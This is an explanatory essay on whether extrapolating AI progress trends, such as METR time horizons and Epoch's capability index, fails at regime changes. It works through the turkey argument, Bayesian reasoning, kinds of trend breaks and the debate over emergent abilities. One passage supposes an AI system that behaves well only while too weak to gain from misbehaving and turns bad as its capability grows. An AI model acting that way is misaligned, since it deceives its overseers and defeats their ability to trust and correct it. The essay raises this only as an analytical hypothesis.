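# Does trend extrapolation fail at the regime changes that matter most for AI?

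## The question and the AI trends it concerns

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to some measure of AI progress over time. The usual objection is that the method misses changes in the process behind the trend, and that the most consequential changes are of this kind. Defenders reply that people who claim to foresee such changes also have a poor record of predicting them.

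One much-discussed trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the "time horizon" of leading models since 2019, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. When plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale, the horizons fall close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 207 days.

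Extending the line gives a forecast for any date. OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows 3.4-fold in a year, so the best model of April 2026 should manage tasks of a little over six hours. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, which gives a range of 5.3 to 8.4 hours. (o3 sits above the line, so starting from the line would lower these figures somewhat.) Progress was faster than this forecast. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, while the same arithmetic gives about 230 minutes for that date.

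For such a forecast to come true, progress must continue at about the same pace, even as AI companies keep changing their chips, data and training methods. Spending on computing power must keep growing at about its past rate, researchers must keep finding better methods about as often, and each round of improvement must add about as many doublings as the last. Kwa and colleagues name some developments that could change the slope of the trend. Training models to act as agents and, eventually, handing AI research over to AI would more likely steepen it, while limits on the growth of computing power could flatten it. Their regression includes none of these developments, only horizons and dates.

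### Trend, extrapolation, regime, regime change

Someone heating a pan of water reads the thermometer once a minute and gets 20, 35, 50 and 65 °C. These readings show a *trend*, a regular movement in a series of measurements, in this case a rise of 15 degrees a minute. *Extrapolation* extends the trend past the last reading, giving 80, 95 and 110 °C for the next three minutes. A *regime* is a period in which the same causes produce a series in the same way, such as the time when the stove's heat is warming liquid water. At 100 °C the water boils, the heat goes into making steam, and the temperature stops rising. This is a *regime change*, or break, which is a change in the process behind a series, so that a curve fitted before it no longer describes what follows.

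The extrapolation was right about minute five and wrong about minute six, and the first four readings gave no sign that the trend would break after minute five. A cook who knew the boiling point could have predicted the break. That would be a theory-based forecast, one derived from a claim about causes rather than from the series' past values. Nobody knows whether AI trends have a similar breaking point, or where it would be.

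### Why a straight line can mean doubling

Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary scale and equal multiplications on a logarithmic one. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. The gains are one, two and four hours, so the curve gets steeper on an ordinary scale. The base-2 logarithms of the same horizons are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. METR fits the equation log(horizon) = α + β × (release date), in which the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope β.

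Small differences in a trend's slope compound into large differences in its forecasts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a long-run doubling time of seven months, and possibly four months in 2024. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 380, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by about 33,000.

Long extrapolations therefore assume that the trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and arrived at mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers noise in the data and choices of method, but not future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, to which the researchers attribute most of their uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's data to a working day, week, month and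 year, and says the dates hold "if the fitted trend continues".

### The time horizon

METR's measure combines how long tasks take people and how often models complete them into one number per model. The original suite held 170 tasks. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script; a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks without such attempts.

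Each model then tries each task about eight times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter, which for o3 means between 18 and 28 minutes instead of 110.

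A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of the measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

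The measure leaves out most kinds of work. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically.

Gains on such tasks may therefore exceed gains elsewhere. In other domains, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. Task lengths also depend on who is timed. "Two hours" means two hours for a capable newcomer, and when METR gave the same issues in its own code to two groups, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

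The slope also depends on which tasks are in the suite, so part of any apparent change of pace can come from a change in the tasks. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days for largely the same models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, finds that the time humans take on a task is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The data on long tasks are thin. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

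### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed test for AI models. It can distinguish only models within a limited range of ability, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones all score near full marks. Most benchmarks therefore quickly stop being useful as models improve. To address this, the research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model.

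Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has one capability, C, that each benchmark has one difficulty, D, and that

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best fit 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test still land on one scale, provided that other models and tests link them.

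The zero point is arbitrary. In the paper it is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, whose α the researchers set to 1. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, released almost two and a half years later, at 2.65. Put into the formula, these values give WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, so an easy test would show all that progress as ten points. (The published index rescales the units.)

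The fit doesn't use dates, yet the capability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. This linear rise is consistent with the doubling in METR's data. Ho and colleagues find that time horizon ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each fixed addition to C therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, and a year's rise of 0.55 units multiplies it by 7.6.

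The index is a single number, so it cannot capture how a model's abilities vary across skills, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A large improvement in one skill might barely change the index, and an improvement in a skill that no benchmark tests cannot change it at all.

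### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into developing a model. It is an input to AI progress, whereas the time horizon and the ECI measure results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, put its growth for leading models at four to six times a year since 2010, drawing on Epoch AI's data. That is a doubling about every five to six months. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

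The review rates compute as one of the more robust signals available because it depends on chips and money. But compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. The series leaves out data quality and better algorithms, which get more out of each calculation. Companies also often keep their compute figures private, so outsiders have to estimate them.

### Two ways of forecasting

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent disputes about AI's future are fundamentally more about how technology changes over time than about the technology itself. The dispute over trend lines fits that description. Both sides can look at the same three series and agree that regimes end, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict when one will end.

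Trend-first forecasters hold that extrapolating steady trends has predicted the future better than telling stories about it. Someone always has a plausible reason why progress must stop or take off, but the trend has often continued anyway. Sarma and colleagues partly agree. They say extrapolation has done "reasonably well in adjacent domains", citing Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, and the relation between compute and model performance has held over several orders of magnitude. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off but a successor takes over, so the chain of S-shaped curves adds up to continued exponential growth. On this view, the end of one method is not necessarily a break in the trend. Moore's law is a less clean example than it looks, though, because, as Sarma and colleagues also note, the chip industry adopted it as a planning target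 and firms worked to meet it.

Theory-first forecasters hold that a curve contains no information about changes in its own causes, so anyone who wants to foresee a break must study those causes. Here too Sarma and colleagues agree: trend extrapolation "assumes continuity; it cannot predict discontinuities", whether breakthroughs or plateaus. Theory-first forecasters do not all expect the same break. Some think that AI systems able to do AI research would compress years of progress into months; others, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think that today's language models lack abilities that more scale will not supply. They can also point to extrapolations that went badly wrong. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal extraction, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought itself, and expected "a straight line to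 infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Part of his error was to apply a rate from something he could measure to something he could not, which a careful trend-first forecaster would also reject. But the theory-first objection applies to well-measured series too. The usual illustration is a turkey that grows more confident in the farmer with every feeding until the day it is slaughtered.

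## The turkey argument, premise by premise

The turkey was originally a chicken in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck, and he remarks that the bird would have done better with "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". The story appears in the chapter *On Induction*, whose main example is the sunrise. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, and Russell asks whether they are in any better position than the chicken. He then states a principle of induction under which repetition makes a prediction more probable but never certain. The probability also depends on the data a person has, so new information may justify a very different figure.

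Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, replaced the bird in Russell's story with a turkey. In *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007), the turkey eats well for a thousand days and is slaughtered on the afternoon of the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. Taleb adds that the turkey's confidence grows with every feeding, so it peaks just before the slaughter, when the danger is greatest. He also adds that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, who expected it all along. Whether something is a "Black Swan", Taleb's term for a surprise with extreme consequences, therefore depends on what the observer knows. The book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, makes the same point about the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

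Neither Russell nor Taleb wrote the story out as a numbered argument about forecasts, but it can take this form:

1. The data come from one regime.
2. "It continues" and "it continues until day T" fit those data equally well, for any day T still to come.
3. So the data cannot choose between them.
4. The breaks fall where the stakes are highest.

If all four statements hold, trend extrapolation fails precisely at the changes that matter most.

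### One regime

The data do come from one regime if we count only the turkey's own experience, which consists entirely of feedings. But the farmer's records for the past ten years include ten Thanksgivings, and anyone with those records could predict the slaughter without a theory of farming.

A single series can also contain breaks. For example, the doubling time in METR's time-horizon series may have shortened in 2024. If it did, forecasters have some evidence about how this trend changes, which the turkey never had about its feedings.

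People learn less from past breaks than one might hope, though. After the stock market crash of 1987, Taleb writes, half of America's traders braced for another crash every October, although nothing similar had preceded the first one. The large American banks did worse. In the summer of 1982 they lost nearly everything they had ever earned when borrowers in South and Central America defaulted together, and a decade later many were close to bankruptcy again after real estate collapsed. A banker in 1990 who looked only at the good years since 1982 had data from a single regime only because he had left out the earlier years.

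### Equal fit

The claim of equal fit is exactly true for a break that comes without warning, because anyone can copy a curve up to the last data point and change it afterwards without changing the fit. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, calls this the inverse problem: many statistical distributions could have produced the same observations, but they give different predictions beyond those observations.

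The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with an invented colour word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after that date will be blue.

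Nobody expects emeralds to be blue after some future date, even though that hypothesis fits every emerald observed so far, so a perfect fit is not enough to make a hypothesis credible. The claim that the time horizon doubles every seven months only until March 2028 fits METR's data as well as the plain trend does, and so does the same claim with any other future month. Anyone who defends one of these dates needs a reason from outside the data series.

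A continuing trend and a coming break do not fit past data quite equally well if the break builds up gradually. Suppose growth that looks exponential at first is really following an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is already 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. With enough data we can therefore distinguish the two, but perhaps not early. A 10% gap would be easy to miss in METR's series, where Claude Opus 4.5 was about 40% above the extrapolation from o3.

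### What a thousand feedings can show

How confident should the turkey be after a thousand feedings? The classic answer is the rule of succession, from Pierre-Simon Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If something has happened n times out of n, the probability that it happens again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumes that the event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening each time. He starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that make the observations more probable. On these assumptions, the turkey's probability of being fed tomorrow is 2/3 after one feeding, 11/12 after ten, and 1001/1002, or 99.9%, after a thousand. The probability rises with each feeding, so the turkey's confidence is highest on its last evening, as the turkey argument says.

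Even by Laplace's rule, the turkey shouldn't be confident about the distant future. Under the same assumptions, the probability of m more feedings in a row after n feedings is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After a thousand feedings, the chance of another thousand is about 50%, and of another five thousand about 17%. Taleb describes an observer who projects a pattern over these spans from a thousand days of data, which requires more confidence than Laplace's rule gives.

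The turkey's situation violates the assumption that every day has the same chance of a feeding. Under that assumption, the order of the days carries no information, but a scheduled slaughter depends entirely on which day it is. The turkey's limited lifespan is not the problem, because a version of the rule for a finite number of trials gives the same result. That version, discussed in Zabell (1989), replaces the unknown chance with the fraction of successes.

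Laplace saw that knowing the causes of an event could change its estimated probability. He counted 1,826,213 sunrises in five thousand years of history and put the odds on another at 1,826,214 to one. But he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Knowing why the turkey is fed would instead lower the probability of another feeding.

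To test the idea of a scheduled end against the data, the turkey has to consider that hypothesis explicitly. Under Bayes' rule, it multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis (its prior) by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the turkey starts with 99% on "the feeding continues" and 1% on "the feeding continues through day 1,000, and slaughter follows on day 1,001". Both hypotheses predict the thousand feedings with certainty, so both priors are multiplied by one and the scheduled end stays at 1%. That is ten times the risk that the rule of succession gives for the next day.

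If the farmer instead had a constant 1% chance of killing the turkey each day, the turkey's probability of surviving a thousand days would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. The table shows what happens to four hypotheses together.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of 1,000 feedings | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feeding continues | 97% | 1 | 98.6% |
| Slaughter on day 1,001 | 1% | 1 | 1.0% |
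| Constant risk of 0.1% a day | 1% | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| Constant risk of 1% a day | 1% | 0.00004 | 0.00004% |

Long survival is therefore strong evidence against a large constant risk, weaker evidence against a small one, and no evidence against an end scheduled for a later date. Taleb goes too far in the caption to his graph of the turkey's life, where he claims that a thousand days of past data reveal nothing about what comes next. He is more careful in the main text, where he says the turkey can learn perhaps a lot about tomorrow, but a little less than it thinks.

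He also compares the turkey to E. J. Smith, later the captain of the Titanic, who supposedly said in 1907 that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about. But the cases differ, because shipwreck is closer to a small risk on every voyage than to a scheduled event like the turkey's slaughter. Years without an accident are good evidence that such a risk is low, and one later sinking doesn't prove that the captain had reasoned badly.

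The calculation for the scheduled end assumed that the turkey suspected one particular day. Suppose instead it suspects only that the slaughter will come on some day among the first 2,000, and spreads its 1% evenly over them. After a thousand feedings, half of those days have passed, and the total suspicion has fallen to about 0.5%. The probability of slaughter on the next day is only about 0.0005%. So a long run of feedings is evidence against a scheduled end that could have come earlier, unless there was a reason, such as the date of Thanksgiving, to expect it later.

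Theories about AI differ in the same way. If a theory says that progress will accelerate sharply only once AI can do nearly all of AI research, smooth progress before that point counts against the theory only if the theory also implies that partial automation should already speed things up.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses how early warnings affect a forecaster's credibility. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe. That dose is harmless, as are the next, larger ones, and the patient eventually stops listening and takes a fatal dose. Alexander argues that if someone warns that a danger may appear at some unknown point, the warning hasn't failed each time the danger doesn't appear.

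The harmless doses are stronger evidence against the doctor if the doctor gave a higher chance of harm. If the doctor estimated a 10% chance for each dose, three harmless doses in a row had a probability of 73%, so they are only weak evidence that the doctor was wrong. The probability was one in a thousand if the estimate was 90% for each dose.

### Where the stakes are highest

The claim that trend extrapolation fails precisely at the break can be true by definition, since a break is where the old curve stops fitting. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's is wrong precisely on the days when the weather changes. We can't tell from this alone how often the weather changes or how large the changes are.

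The phrase can also mean that breaks tend to come at the moments with the largest consequences, which is premise 4. This is a factual claim that might be false, and it needs a causal argument to support it. A trend can break harmlessly, as when water in a heated pan reaches 100 °C and its temperature stops rising.

The farmer feeds the turkey in order to slaughter it, so the trend and its end have the same cause. Taleb extends the story to any situation in which "the same hand that feeds you can be the one that wrings your neck". The banks he discusses are an example, because the same loans that brought in steady profits could all go bad at once.

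An AI trend would need a comparable link. One possibility is an AI system that behaves well only while it is too weak to gain from behaving badly. Growing capability would improve its record at first, then lead it to behave badly. Another is that progress in AI changes who does the research, which changes the pace of progress. The turkey argument doesn't establish whether either link exists, which depends on facts about AI systems and AI research.

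In *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems explainable afterwards. Every Black Swan is therefore unexpected and important, but it doesn't follow that most breaks in trends are important, because the definition excludes minor ones.

Taleb's financial data support the argument better. He reports that a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed, accounted for close to 99% of the variation over the twenty years to 2008 in a portfolio of derivatives exposed to British interest rates. A forecaster who was right about every other day would still have missed almost all of that variation. Taleb considers this typical of socio-economic variables. AI capability measures have so far looked different, with the best models' scores in Epoch's index rising roughly in a straight line.

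He also explains that rare events are hard to estimate from data. He suggests that it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate how often a once-in-1,000-days event happens, and 15,000 or more for a once-in-5,000-days event. By that standard, METR's series, which covers about seven years, is far too short for estimating how often a once-in-twenty-years break occurs. This supports a weaker version of premise 4. If the largest changes are also the rarest, past data are least useful for learning about the changes that matter most to forecasters.

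However, large consequences can happen without a break in the trend. Taleb himself counts some slow developments as Black Swans, such as the computer, which transformed society over decades with little noticeable change from day to day. Kwa and colleagues' trend line reaches tasks that take a person a month of work in mid-2029, without a change in slope. If AI can do such tasks by then, the forecasters who expected no break will have foreseen one of the most consequential developments of the decade.

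### Does the argument prove too much?

The strongest objection to the turkey argument is that the argument applies to every trend at all times. Someone could have made it on any of the turkey's thousand mornings, or in any year of Moore's law, including the years when the law held. It also doesn't indicate which way a trend will break, since the data fit a stall in 2028 and a takeoff in 2028 equally well. Because the argument applies in the same way to sunrises and chip densities, it can't be a reason to distrust AI trends in particular.

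In its most general form, this is David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume as arguing that every inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes that nature is uniform. Logic alone cannot prove that uniformity, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot support it either, because any argument from experience already presupposes it.

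But Hume's problem affects theory-based forecasts just as much. The butcher knows what happens at Thanksgiving from earlier Thanksgivings, and the cook trusts the boiling point of water because water has boiled there before. *On Induction* makes the same point about the sunrise. People can appeal to the laws of motion rather than past sunrises, but their only reason to expect those laws to hold tomorrow is that they have held until now. Hume's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer either trends or theories.

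A defender of the turkey argument can accept all of this, concede that the argument is not evidence of a coming break, and still make a smaller claim about where such evidence must come from. More data from the same regime make the estimate of the slope more precise, but they don't change the probability of a later break that comes without warning. To change that probability, forecasters need to know about the causes of the trend or how often similar trends have broken.

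Russell's example of the swans illustrates this. Someone who has seen a great many white swans and no others can soundly conclude that all swans are probably white. If they then learn that colour varies a good deal within many animal species, they should become less confident, though their earlier reasoning was not at fault. For AI, the corresponding facts would include how long spending on chips can keep growing.

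This reply saves the argument but gives up the claim that AI trend forecasts will fail. It claims only that the trend alone cannot rule out a break, and it is easy to infer too much from that in either direction. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander mocks people who conclude that AI will be fine because its future is completely uncertain. It would be just as mistaken to conclude that a break is coming because nobody can rule one out.

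Taleb is wary of theory-first forecasting. He grants that science can remove a Black Swan, as the butcher's knowledge does, but adds that it can also create one by convincing people that the event cannot happen. His example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on the methods of two Nobel-winning economists and collapsed in 1998. He argues that estimating the probability of a rarer event takes more theory, and that theories are fragile. He advises limiting the harm a surprise could do, which often requires no forecast.

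## Kinds of regime change, and which of them a trend line misses

Regime changes can take different shapes on a graph. The temperature of the heated pan levels off, while the turkey's food drops to nothing overnight. Some of the breaks that worry AI forecasters would not appear on the graph at all.

The table shows five kinds of regime change. It uses an imaginary measure of AI capability that starts at 1 and doubles every year, so a curve fitted to the first few years predicts 16, 32 and 64 for years 4 to 6.

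| What happens | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Level jump (fourfold, in year 4) | 8 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Slope change (doubling every six months from year 3) | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Saturation (ceiling at 40) | 6.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 24.6 |
| Threshold effect | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Broken relation | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

In a *level jump*, a quantity jumps to a new value at once and then grows at the same rate as before. The old curve fits perfectly until the jump, then is too low by a factor of four from year 4 on. The jump is equivalent to two years of progress. The curve's growth rate is still right, so a forecaster can correct the forecast by moving the line up.

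A *slope change* alters the rate of growth. The fitted curve is still correct at the moment of the break, but its error then grows from twofold after one year to eightfold after three. In a noisy series, the first miss may look like random variation.

*Saturation* means that growth slows as a quantity approaches a limit. An extrapolated trend fails gradually in this case. In the example, the curve is already about 20% too high in year 3, when it still looks like a decent fit, and more than twice the true value by year 6. On a benchmark, the limit may come from the test rather than the technology.

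In a *threshold effect*, the consequences change greatly when a smoothly moving quantity passes a certain value. Suppose a system becomes able to run a laboratory unaided once the measure passes 20. The fitted curve stays accurate throughout, including its value of 32 for year 5, but a forecaster who didn't know that 20 mattered would still be surprised by the new ability.

The last kind is a *relation between two quantities that stops holding*. People often follow a measure because it has tracked something else they care about. In the 1960s economists fitted a curve that linked high unemployment to low inflation, but in the 1970s both were high in America. A small example from language models is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which usually falls as the model becomes more useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci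 (2025), describes an experiment in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a shift in the kind of data. A trend line for perplexity would have missed this difference, however well it fitted.

Further measurements of the same series will eventually reveal a level jump, a slope change or saturation. Detecting a threshold effect or a broken relation also requires tracking the consequences.

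### How smooth improvement gives an abrupt result

Suppose an AI agent works through a task of 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^100. At 95% per step, the success rate is about 0.6%. At 99% it is about 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. A gain of less than five percentage points in reliability per step therefore takes the agent from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

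Someone who counted only finished tasks would have had little warning of the rise. When the agent gets 95% of steps right, a test with 100 such tasks has a 55% chance of recording no successes, so the agent would often look no better than one that gets half its steps wrong. The whole rise could have been calculated in advance from the agent's accuracy on individual steps.

The same improvement looks gradual when measured by task length. If the agent makes errors on 5% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. With errors on 1% of steps, that length rises to 69 steps, and with errors on 0.1%, to 693. Cutting the error rate by some factor lengthens the task by about the same factor. This is one way a time horizon could grow steadily while the success rate on any particular long task jumps abruptly.

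Real agents can notice mistakes and fix them. If the agent that errs on 5% of steps fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.5% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61%. A modest new skill can therefore have a large effect on long tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't fully independent in practice. If one hard step causes most of the failures, better reliability on the other 99 changes little.

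Feedback is another source of abrupt results. Suppose better AI helps researchers improve AI further, and let k, the *loop gain*, be the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. The first unit leads to k more units, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Raising k by 0.09 therefore increases the total from 2 to only about 2.4 if k starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 100 if it starts at 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the rounds no longer shrink and the total grows without limit. The same threshold applies to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

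The formula leaves out time. At k = 1.1, each round of improvement is 10% larger than the one before, so the improvements double in size after about seven rounds. That takes about seven years if a round lasts a year, and less than two months if it lasts a week. The gain k can also fall again if the easiest improvements run out or experiments have to wait for chips. A forecast that k will pass 1 is incomplete without estimates of how long a round takes and how long k will stay above 1.

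Progress can also accelerate without anything passing a threshold. Let people improve AI by a constant 1 unit a year, and let AI add 10% of its own level, Q, each year:

dQ/dt = 1 + 0.1 × Q

If Q starts at zero, the loop sustains itself from the start, but AI's contribution is at first too small to notice, and Q rises almost in a straight line. After about seven years, AI contributes as much as people do, and progress is twice as fast as it was at the start. Extending the early line gives 20 for year 20, whereas the equation gives 64.

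Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects gradual change, argues that when AI takes over the work of improving itself, it will at first improve at about the pace people had set, because if it could go much faster, it would have taken over earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sharp threshold, cites the evolution of humans from earlier hominids as evidence that progress can speed up suddenly above some level of ability. Both positions are consistent with the smooth growth seen so far.

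### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near chance as training compute grows, then rises steeply. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did so at about 10^23. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

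One of their cases also counts against theory-based forecasts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times as much compute.

Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

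Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain both cases. If an answer of five tokens (the short pieces of text a language model produces) counts only when every token is right, accuracy is roughly the per-token probability raised to the fifth power, just as success on the 100-step task is p^100. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets full credit once it assigns the right option the highest probability, so a tiny change in probability can flip its score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general version in which a model's underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale, but the test reports only whether that score exceeds a threshold, so the result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

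Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers in the same outputs, the jump turned into steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

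Gaps between model sizes can exaggerate a jump too. The four GPT-3 models available for the study had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest had 26 times as many as the next, so a gradual rise between the two would have looked like a jump.

In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, Schaeffer suggests that people can perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The research supports a narrower conclusion, that some of the reported emergent abilities are mirages, and explicitly allows that models may have real ones.

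Berti and colleagues object to the replacement metrics. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one token wrong, although it is off by 7,000. Counting tokens may make progress look smooth by giving credit for useless answers. They also cite jumps that remained under metrics with partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation. The translation example is weak because it uses BLEU, which gives credit for matching runs of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that small changes in the error rate can change BLEU scores sharply.

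Jumps that appear under continuous scores are harder to explain away. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Du and colleagues (2024), who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam persisted under two continuous scores, one of which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The abilities appeared once the training loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of the model's size. This looks like a threshold effect, in which an ability appears abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to learn the facts abruptly at a certain model size, and at a certain share of biographies in the data. These transitions were visible in the loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)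 also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. Training starts from random values that differ from run to run. When the researchers trained the same small model many times, near the size at which an ability appears, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but any single run was likely to fall clearly into one group. The two groups were still visible when performance was measured with a continuous loss.

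This matters for forecasts because developers rarely train a large model more than once. Suppose the chance that a model acquires an ability is 10% at one size, 50% at the next and 90% at a third. A developer who trains one model at each size has an 81% chance of seeing failure at the smallest and success at the largest. The developer would then see a sudden jump and could not tell that the underlying probability had risen smoothly.

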